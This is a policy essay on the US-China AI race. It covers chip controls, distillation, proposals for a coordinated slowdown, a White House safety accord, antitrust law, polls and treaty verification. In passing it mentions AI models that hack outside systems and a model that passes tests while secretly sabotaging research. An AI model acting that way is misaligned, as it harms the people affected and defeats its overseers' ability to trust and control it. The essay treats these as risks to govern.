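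In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. In February 2025 Amodei discussed the objection that China would jump ahead if safety laws slowed American companies with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese politics and technology. "That argument is absolutely correct," he said. In an action plan that July, the Trump administration called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected to the Statement on Superintelligence because a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report.

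By 2026, people who shared most of these premises were drawing opposite conclusions. Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), but he still asked American companies to slow down. Two weeks later, Donald Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that it was leading China "by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). A country with a large lead can slow down for a while without losing it, so if Trump is right about the lead, he has less reason to refuse on competitive grounds.

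### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap range from a few months to many years, depending on what people measure. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores for general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are Chinese. The research group Epoch AI made a similar comparison for cybersecurity in October, and had earlier surveyed the world's large AI computing clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Amodei has given his own estimates, including one for chipmaking that appears in Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

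| Measure | China's position | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | About 3 months behind (December 2026) | Raschka |
| Cybersecurity | 6–7 months behind (October 2026) | Epoch AI |
| Frontier models overall | Rarely more than 6–12 months behind (November 2026) | Amodei |
| Known AI supercomputers | 15% of total performance, against 75% for the United States (March 2025) | Epoch AI |
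| Making advanced chips | "Many years" behind (January 2026) | Amodei |

The two benchmark estimates cover only publicly available models. American developers have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between the two countries' best models may be wider. Chinese companies may also be holding back stronger models.

Months are also a less reliable measure of the gap when progress is speeding up. If other American developers have sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, a company three months behind today is missing as much progress as a company six months behind was in early 2025.

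China is therefore close behind in models, but not in the chips used to build them. The two gaps can differ so much because a developer can copy much of what makes a model capable, but cannot copy a chip factory in a few months.

### Chips, copying and open release

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling computing power. A developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and has to keep its training runs smaller. It can also run fewer copies of a finished model, which matters more now that models do much of the research.

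Chinese companies can get around US export controls, which the government has also loosened. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also asked it to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The Trump administration had meanwhile allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In January Amodei compared sales of this kind to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

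Chip controls do little against distillation. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil Claude and GPT models, ABC News reported. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. The White House had made a similar accusation of theft "on an industrial scale" in April. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that there was no evidence, according to Zhou (2026), in *China urges US to abandon bias following AI IP claims*. Distillation is common, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is very different from distilling your own.

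Stealing a model's weights would close the gap much faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies generally reach only level two or three of the five security levels for model weights, and that state hackers can probably get past that level of protection. They conclude that a rival might always catch up by stealing the leader's model. But a thief still needs chips to run the model and skilled staff to improve it, so chip controls and good security work better together than alone.

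Open release gives everyone, including American companies, access to near-frontier models. Raschka estimated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leaders, twice as far behind as the best Chinese one. Open release also limits what a later pause can do, because nobody can recall the copies if researchers discover that a model is dangerous.

This copying makes an American lead short-lived, but it also weakens the case against slowing down. If American companies released stronger models less often, Chinese developers who learn from those models would have less to learn and would have to make more of the advances themselves, with fewer chips.

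### Whether a larger lead would buy time

Amodei's plan resembles Aschenbrenner's. Chip controls would widen the American lead, and American companies would use some of that lead to work on safety. How well the plan works depends on how much the controls slow China.

Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, measured in months of work at full American speed, and all its companies slow down together. The table shows how long the lead would last.

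| American pace | If China moves at full American speed | If controls hold China to three quarters of that |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Lead stays at 8 months | Lead grows by 3 months a year |
| Three-quarters speed | Gone after 32 months | Lead stays at 8 months |
| Half speed | Gone after 16 months | Gone after 32 months |
| Halt | Gone after 8 months | Gone after about 11 months |

If China moves at full speed, American companies can delay for a total of eight months before they lose their lead, however they spread the delay out. If controls hold China to three quarters of that speed, the companies can gain about 11 months by halting or 16 by working at half speed. The three-quarters figure is a guess, but other figures would give a similar pattern. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, so he needs the controls to work, and if they do, slowing down gains more time than halting.

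No single American developer can use this lead to slow down, because its nearest rival is another American developer a few months away. The lead is useful only if a law or an agreement slows them all. Competition with China is a poor reason to oppose such a law if the law would still leave the United States ahead.

The government would also have to want to use its lead to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply to Aschenbrenner in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration has pursued dominance in AI while showing little concern for alignment. They also doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States built superintelligence and then dictated the terms of a safety regime. Trump's remarks in September support their first point, since he treated the lead as something to keep and did not suggest using any of it for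 safety.

### Whether China is racing, and whether it would stop

People who say that China is racing towards superintelligence can point to Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap towards it in autumn 2025, with more than $53 billion of investment. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Chinese government shares this aim. They see none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as though it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors are technology companies, which benefit if the US government fears a foreign rival.

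Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments had invested relatively little in frontier models, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many developers published their weights. A state that expected AI to give it control of the world would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models. This is good evidence about the state's intentions but weaker evidence about companies, since a company that is behind may publish its models to win users from the leaders.

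The evidence therefore suggests that the Chinese government does not have a plan to win a race to superintelligence. The argument for not slowing down can hold without such a plan, as long as Chinese companies keep improving their models because customers want better ones, and few people doubt that they will.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in both China and the United States, calls the belief that China would carry on and win if the Americans stopped "complete BS". In September, China's foreign ministry said the country had no plans to slow down, which is evidence against his view. But the ministry was responding to an essay by the head of an American company, at a time when the American president opposed any slowdown, so its statement is weak evidence of how China would answer a real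 offer from the US government.

Chinese officials have been much more supportive of AI safety measures than of slowing down. Xi Jinping called for AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and the two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On 19 November, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Xi urged both countries to address the security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump opposed global rules at the same meeting, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The head of China's Ministry of State Security, the main intelligence agency, has also called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks.

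None of these statements includes an offer to limit capabilities. A government can support human control of AI and still want its companies to build stronger models as quickly as they can. Several American companies hold roughly the same position. But the statements do make it harder to claim that Chinese leaders have no interest in the problem.

### What Chinese rules require and companies do

China regulated public AI services before the United States did, though mainly to control political content. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or that endangers national security. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

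An official technical document from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, explains how to do the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

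Such tests could catch a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb, but they would be much less useful against a model that behaves well under questioning and sabotages research inside the company. Chinese rules restrict what a chatbot may say more than American rules do, but they are looser about models that developers build for their own use. The Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China, while California requires large developers to report regularly on the risks of models they use internally.

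China has since widened its official guidance. Version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI, among other dangers, but the framework does not bind companies.

Chinese companies have made promises similar to those of Western ones. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed voluntary commitments that included safety testing. But Chinese developers publish safety results for few of their models, and Zhipu and Minimax have not published a safety framework.

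This record supports the claim that Chinese developers disclose less. It is much less clear whether their models are more dangerous, because outsiders cannot compare unpublished tests, and the worst known incident of 2026 involved American models. Chinese companies could become more dangerous as they catch up if their safety work lags behind their capabilities.

The claim about use has better support. A government that requires chatbots to uphold its political values would probably require the same of much stronger systems, and could use them to watch and censor people more effectively. This is a serious reason to prefer an American lead, but it does not show that American companies can control what they build, and a system that nobody controls would not spread American values.

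### What coming first would be worth

Some critics of the race argument doubt its third step, that the winner would gain a large and lasting advantage. Others accept this step and argue that it makes racing more dangerous.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mostly doubt that winning an AI race would let a country dominate its rivals. They picture AI progress as a series of levels. Domination might require being at level 30 while the rival is at 15, whereas people who want to race tend to assume that, at some level, a one-level lead is enough. A lead as large as 15 levels would be hard to build when rivals can steal weights, copy from public models or sabotage data centres. Turning better AI into military power would also take time, because armies need large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has advanced more slowly than software.

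An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could open up a large lead before rivals had time to react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that developers are most likely to lose control during such rapid progress. A country would have to keep control of the system to gain a decisive advantage from it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant for the sake of argument that the winner would gain this advantage. They point out that it would have to come suddenly, since otherwise other countries could keep up. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that could threaten to answer an attack with nuclear weapons would not be at the winner's mercy. But if a project might disarm China's nuclear forces, China would have reason to attack it before it was finished.

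This leads to a dilemma about spying. If China can steal the research, it will keep pace and the race will gain the United States little. If it cannot, it may use force. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out, none of them attractive:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide how close it was, but a project of this size would show up in power use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
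- China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Other scholars think war is less likely than this suggests. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over data centres that look harmless. They also think officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely but also leave governments unprepared for a loss of control. They worry more about a crisis in which one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very quickly. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a crisis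 to start.

A race could also make an accidental war more likely. Governments might give AI more say in military decisions to react faster, leaving people less time to question a false alarm. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they had the stronger systems. One might also enter a confrontation without knowing the other had already hacked its networks.

### How racing could defeat its own purpose

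The risk of losing control makes a race to build superintelligence different from an ordinary arms race. If China beats the United States in a race for better fighter aircraft, China gains what the United States loses. But if a Chinese or American company loses control of a superintelligence, both countries suffer. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States therefore has a selfish interest in helping China build AI safely. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

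Sharing alignment research is one of the few proposals in this debate that a country could carry out alone and without slowing down. Some of this research would be riskier to share, because some methods that make a model more reliable also make it more useful, including to an army. But research that helps only with detecting deception, for example, would do little harm to the United States if China used it.

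Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing undermines the safety research that is meant to make it acceptable. Much of that research measures how dangerous a model is, which helps only if somebody can stop or delay a model that fails. A country determined to come first makes that difficult. Other protections are slow because parliaments need time to pass laws, and governments need time to negotiate agreements and keep dangerous systems away from criminals. Faster AI speeds up this work much less than it speeds up programming.

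Their example assumes that a race doubles the speed of development. Researchers then have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that better models help with safety research, which is true, but competing companies have strong reasons to use those models to improve capabilities first.

An American crash programme might also prompt China to start racing if it wasn't already. Chinese leaders would take the programme as a sign that the United States expects AI to give it dominance, and that a shared slowdown is out of reach. The effect is likely to be stronger on governments than on Chinese companies, which already have plenty of commercial reasons to hurry.

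Even a clear American victory might not protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled the winning system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup far easier. A secret, hurried project would also leave little time for Congress or the public to decide who should control it. Supporters of an American lead can reply that American courts, elections and newspapers at least give people a chance to resist. That chance is worth something, but only if those institutions would still work against people who control a superintelligence.

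### How well the critics' case holds up

Katzke and Futerman give an example of why a government might build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead, because that carries a 10% chance of disaster rather than 20%.

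The example depends heavily on the 20% figure. If an agreement, or just a calmer relationship, brought it below 10%, holding back would be the safer choice. So a government that believes the example should first try hard to reduce that figure. The example also treats Chinese domination as no better than human extinction, and few people would agree. When the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the fear that the first atomic bomb test might set fire to the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

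The critics are less convincing when they argue that cooperation needs little trust. Katzke and Futerman write that checks on an agreement "could be far from perfect", but they also assume that states dread being at a rival's mercy, and such a state would want very good checks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what to do about an opponent that is certain to race. They think this case is unrealistic because no country is certain to race and each can influence the other. This is a reasonable view of governments, but a country that made every effort to cooperate and failed would still have to decide what to do.

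One possible answer is deterrence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence. The sabotage would begin in secret, then escalate to open cyberattacks, with missiles only as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could delay superintelligence, but not for long, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without huge, easily targeted data centres. It could also become very dangerous. If data centres became hard to hack, missiles would be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at a site it had misidentified.

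Doubts about the winner's advantage weaken arguments on both sides. If a lead of a few months is not decisive, the United States would lose little by giving up a few months, and the case against slowing down unilaterally is weak. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts also weaken the warning that a race will lead to a preventive war, since nobody has much reason to attack a project that can't give its owner control of the world. The fear of losing control of AI remains either way. There is also still a more modest reason to worry about falling behind, because a country six months behind in cybersecurity could find its power grid or hospitals exposed even if nobody could conquer it.

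### The same argument from Beijing

Nearly every step of the American argument also applies from China's side. Chinese officials face a country that is ahead in models and further ahead in chips, and whose president says he will not slow AI development. They can also read American statements about the purpose of that lead, such as Amodei's 2024 statement that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Chinese strategists consider mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons between China and the United States important for stability, and superintelligence might end that vulnerability. A Chinese official who accepted the American argument would conclude that China must not slow down alone.

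A joint slowdown may also look unfair to China, which is behind. If both countries stopped today, the United States would keep its lead, and if chip controls stayed in force, China would have trouble catching up once development resumed. This helps explain China's reaction to Amodei's essay. Its foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China.

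That reading is partly accurate. In his essay, Amodei did ask the United States to restrict China's access to chips, but he also wrote that global pacing would require China's cooperation. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing would ask, if the United States wants help with frontier safety while restricting frontier computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" The United States could offer to ease the chip controls in exchange for limits that both sides can check, but Amodei treated the controls mainly as a way to stay ahead.

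China's ruling party guards its power closely, so it is unlikely to want an AI system it cannot control. After the September summit, ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported analysts' view that the United States and China share the risk but are still competing. Each government can sincerely say it wants safety and still cite the other as the reason it cannot slow down.

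### Countries with few frontier developers

The argument about stopping alone hardly applies to Britain or most members of the European Union. If Britain banned the training of stronger models, Google DeepMind's London staff might move or do other work, and Google could train its models elsewhere. Stopping France's Mistral would not delay the world's best model. Such countries would take on the disadvantages of a national pause and gain almost no safety.

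Countries without a leading AI developer would still suffer fully from a catastrophe that started in California or Hangzhou. If the winner of the race gained lasting dominance, they would be subject to it, and their prospects would depend on the winner's generosity. An American lead is probably better for most of them than a Chinese one. But because they cannot win the race, they have more reason than the leaders do to favor rules over racing. They can also ask for a slowdown without giving up much themselves, so China and the United States may discount their requests.

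Other countries have some ways to influence the United States and China. The EU can set conditions for selling American and Chinese models in its market. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and publishes findings that developers might have preferred to keep private. The Netherlands has the most direct influence, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Without Dutch cooperation, American controls on China would be much weaker, and limiting the world's supply of AI chips would be nearly impossible.

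## Slowing down together: company coordination, law and treaties

The competition argument is against a company or country stopping alone. It loses most of its force if rivals slow down at the same time and can see each other doing it. An American law could make this happen among American companies. The United States and China would need an agreement, and because no court could enforce it, each side would need ways to check on the other.

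### From the employees' letter to a draft law

"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 statement by AI company employees, asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories, slightly fewer than Nolan did. The signatories did not have to agree on when anyone should use the tools, which probably made the statement easier to sign.

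By September, company heads were discussing a slowdown themselves. Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Amodei published his plan the next day. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
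2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei does not insist on this order, but the first step makes the others easier because a company is more likely to slow down if someone it trusts can confirm that its rivals have too. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and without conditions.

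Altman, Musk and Hassabis gave up little at that stage by quickly offering their support, since a company doesn't have to act on the second and third steps until others agree.

In November, Amodei turned the second step into five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives a fuller account of them.

| Principle | What the law would require | Nearest thing in force |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess every frontier model when its training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | California's rules on internal models and incidents |
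| Testing and auditing | Agencies, or testers they license, look for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security dangers; the government can block a release or a training run | The voluntary US framework for examining models before release |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access check that safety practices work as described | Anthropic's voluntary arrangement |
| Speed limit | A new frontier model waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it helps build later ones | Anthropic's 14-day trial |
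| Pacing | A qualified agency blocks models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security | Companies' own thresholds |

Parekh points out that the second and fifth principles together come close to requiring a licence to train. An agency with that power could pause one model at a time, although Amodei says he opposes pausing. A developer could end such a pause by improving its safeguards, but could not shorten a fixed six-month one.

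In September Amodei had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a developer for making its models safer. But Anthropic's tests for its own thresholds often gave no clear answer, and an agency would have the same problem. A developer with unclear results could continue if the agency had to prove that the model was dangerous, but would have to stop if the developer had to prove that it was safe.

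### What a waiting period would do

The speed limit, the newest of the five ideas, is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps to build a better one sooner. To see why the length of the wait matters, suppose a developer needs six months to build its next model, and each new model makes research one and a half times as fast as the last one did. While a new model waits, the company keeps using older ones.

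| Wait before a model can help with research | Second new model ready | Fourth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 10.0 | Month 14.4 | Month 16.4 |
| 14 days | Month 10.2 | Month 14.9 | Month 17.2 |
| Two and a half months | Month 10.8 | Month 16.9 | Month 20.1 |

Without a wait, the gaps between models shrink so quickly that the formula produces an unlimited number of models by month 18. No real company could do that, because chips and experiments would hold it back, but the result illustrates what people fear. The longer wait adds less than a month of delay at first and almost four months by the sixth model. Like a speed limit, it hardly affects a developer that is moving slowly.

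Anthropic's own wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) interprets this as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. It also matches the competition argument's prediction that a company will accept a short delay alone but will want a law before it accepts a long one.

The waiting period would be harder to enforce than to state. When an engineer asks a new model to fix software, it may be unclear whether the work is improving the next model. If the company sells the model during the waiting period, a rival can use it for research unless the law also covers the rival. Evaluators inside each company could read the records of how staff use a model, but they would still need a rule for unclear cases.

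### OpenAI's alternative

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

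OpenAI suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. It is

e^(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 to four successive words has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing each time among four equally likely words. A lower score is better.

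Perplexity is a practical measure because anyone with access to a model and an agreed set of texts can calculate it. But a legal limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes a model dangerous, which comes after it has learned to predict text. Training a model to carry out tasks, giving it better tools or running more copies can make it far better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company could therefore keep a model's perplexity above the limit and still make it much more capable. OpenAI says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is closer to the real concern, but there is no agreed way to score it.

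The post does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Parekh notes that it gives government no role, while Amodei wants Congress to act. Without an enforcer, each company under OpenAI's plan would have to guess whether the others were complying, which is the problem shared rules are meant to solve.

### The White House accord

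The only joint agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here is simply the Trump administration's name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should establish:

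- monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unintended hacking
- an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, to which the other three report

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says laws might eventually make sense, but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

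Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility. On the day the companies signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The fourth layer, a board committee that hears directly from safety staff, might have helped in such a case. But the same executives could ignore the accord without breaking any law written for it. They would risk embarrassment, and perhaps claims that they had misled customers or investors.

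The accord does not mention speed. Gan concludes from his model of the race that the accord will not slow development, because each company still gains as much as before from arriving first. The accord's audits can reduce the danger at a given speed. They may matter more later, because auditors who already know a company's systems could then check whether it was keeping to a common limit.

### Antitrust law

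American companies cannot simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to produce less as illegal without considering whether it had benefits. Customers who sue and win can collect three times their losses.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The claim looks weak if it rests on public support for new laws, because American courts generally protect companies that ask the government for regulation, even when it would reduce competition. Companies can also hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. A public offer to slow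 down if named rivals do the same would be riskier, since it looks more like an invitation to a deal.

Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court refused to consider whether competition itself was unsafe and left that kind of decision to Congress. There is also a good reason to restrict such agreements. If companies could legally agree to slow down, they could also agree to delay safety features that cost them money. In 1969 the US government accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting guilt.

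Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies talk about safety. Altman said that safety work does not need to wait for one. They may both be right, because they probably had different activities in mind. Companies can already share research on how to detect deception, report incidents to one another or write technical standards with little legal risk, especially if they don't discuss prices or release dates. An agreement to limit training would carry much more legal risk.

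Most of the antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough to let companies share safety research. For a slowdown, the simplest solution is a law that sets the limit, because companies that obey it don't need to make an agreement that an antitrust court could forbid. Antitrust law therefore makes it harder for companies to agree to slow down voluntarily, but it is a poor reason to oppose legislation.

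### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency or a law comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Axios reported that Sacks used the phrase to describe Amodei's November plan. Critics had raised similar suspicions in June, when Anthropic asked for the option of a pause a few days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Scientific American reported that sceptics saw Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the frontier while the company keeps racing towards it.

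The charge that safety rules and a coordinated slowdown favor leading AI companies has some basis. Evaluators, auditors and risk reports cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they take up more of its budget. A company with good contacts in Washington may also help decide what counts as adequate safety. A slowdown at the frontier keeps the leaders ahead, at least if it binds everyone equally.

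But several parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company that mainly wanted protection. Incumbents that seek regulatory capture usually want a single national rule that overrides the states and shields them from lawsuits. Lotz quotes Amodei as writing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that on most points states could still pass stricter laws. Amodei also says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from claims for the harm they cause.

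OpenAI proposed its own federal law in June. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the proposal as a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. It appeared in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, when Congress was looking for a text, and this timing gave OpenAI influence whether or not its ideas were good.

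Karpf's objection is almost the opposite of Sacks's. He worries about companies policing themselves, as the accord allows, and thinks regulation can change market incentives. Lawmakers can reduce both dangers. They can exempt small developers, as California does with its revenue threshold, choose evaluators whom the companies do not pay or appoint, and make the agency publish its reasons. Amodei asks for a defined process instead of arbitrary and secretive decisions. Such a process would benefit Anthropic, whose models were frozen in June, as well as any smaller company facing the same agency.

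### What voters say

A pacing law would have to pass Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing broad AI legislation. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

Polls show wide support for caution, though the amount depends on the question.

| Poll of American adults or voters | What people chose between | Result |
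|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | Slowing down or speeding up AI development | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Supporting or opposing a pause on some AI development, after hearing that experts disagreed about it | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
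| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable; 5% for fast development with little regulation |

More people support going slower in general than support a specific pause, particularly when they hear that some experts oppose the pause. The Gallup question may overstate support for going slower, because it combines AI safety with data security, which worries people who have never thought about losing control of AI. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on superintelligence, which is a reason to prefer Gallup's figures where the two organizations' figures overlap.

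None of the questions covered what the United States should do if China did not slow down. In the same Gallup survey, about four in five people said it was important for the country to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many of them must also have supported the safety rules, so voters, much like Amodei, seem to want both a lead in AI and limits on its development.

These polls are also older than the breaches of 2026. The midterm elections are more recent but harder to interpret. Candidates for governor who wanted tougher rules on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to Parekh, but people can dislike a data centre because of its electricity use without having any opinion about superintelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a campaign called Team Human, which is trying to build public demand for an international agreement to slow AI down.

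### What an agreement with China would have to limit

Capability thresholds suit a domestic law, under which evaluators can examine a company's models, better than they suit a treaty. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other test its best unreleased systems, because testing might reveal military abilities or help the tester copy the systems. Negotiators would probably have to start with thresholds based on computing power, which is easier to measure from outside.

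Training a model with 10²⁶ computing operations, the size at which California's law begins to apply, would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips three months. This assumes each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With cooling and networking, such a cluster uses roughly 45 megawatts, as much electricity as a town. It needs a large building, a strong grid connection and chips that only a few manufacturers supply.

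A fixed limit on computing power weakens over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is Anthropic's rule of thumb, the same model needs about 3,600 chips after two years and 1,200 after three. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research on algorithms, which inspectors would find very hard to police because researchers can test ideas in small experiments.

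Limits on training would also miss some of the danger. A country could stop training larger models and still make its existing ones more capable with further rounds of training, or run many more copies of them to do research. If the concern is recursive self-improvement, the agreement has to cover the use of AI in AI research, which can happen on the same machines that serve ordinary customers. The agreement would also need rules on open release.

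Such an agreement would have serious drawbacks. People would go without some of the benefits of stronger AI, companies and their investors would lose money, and the United States would give up part of its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, and a government with the power to monitor large computers might abuse it. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a limit of one or two years than for a permanent one.

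### How each side could check

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to monitor large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would then take a sample of chips and test whether the recorded training could have produced their snapshots.

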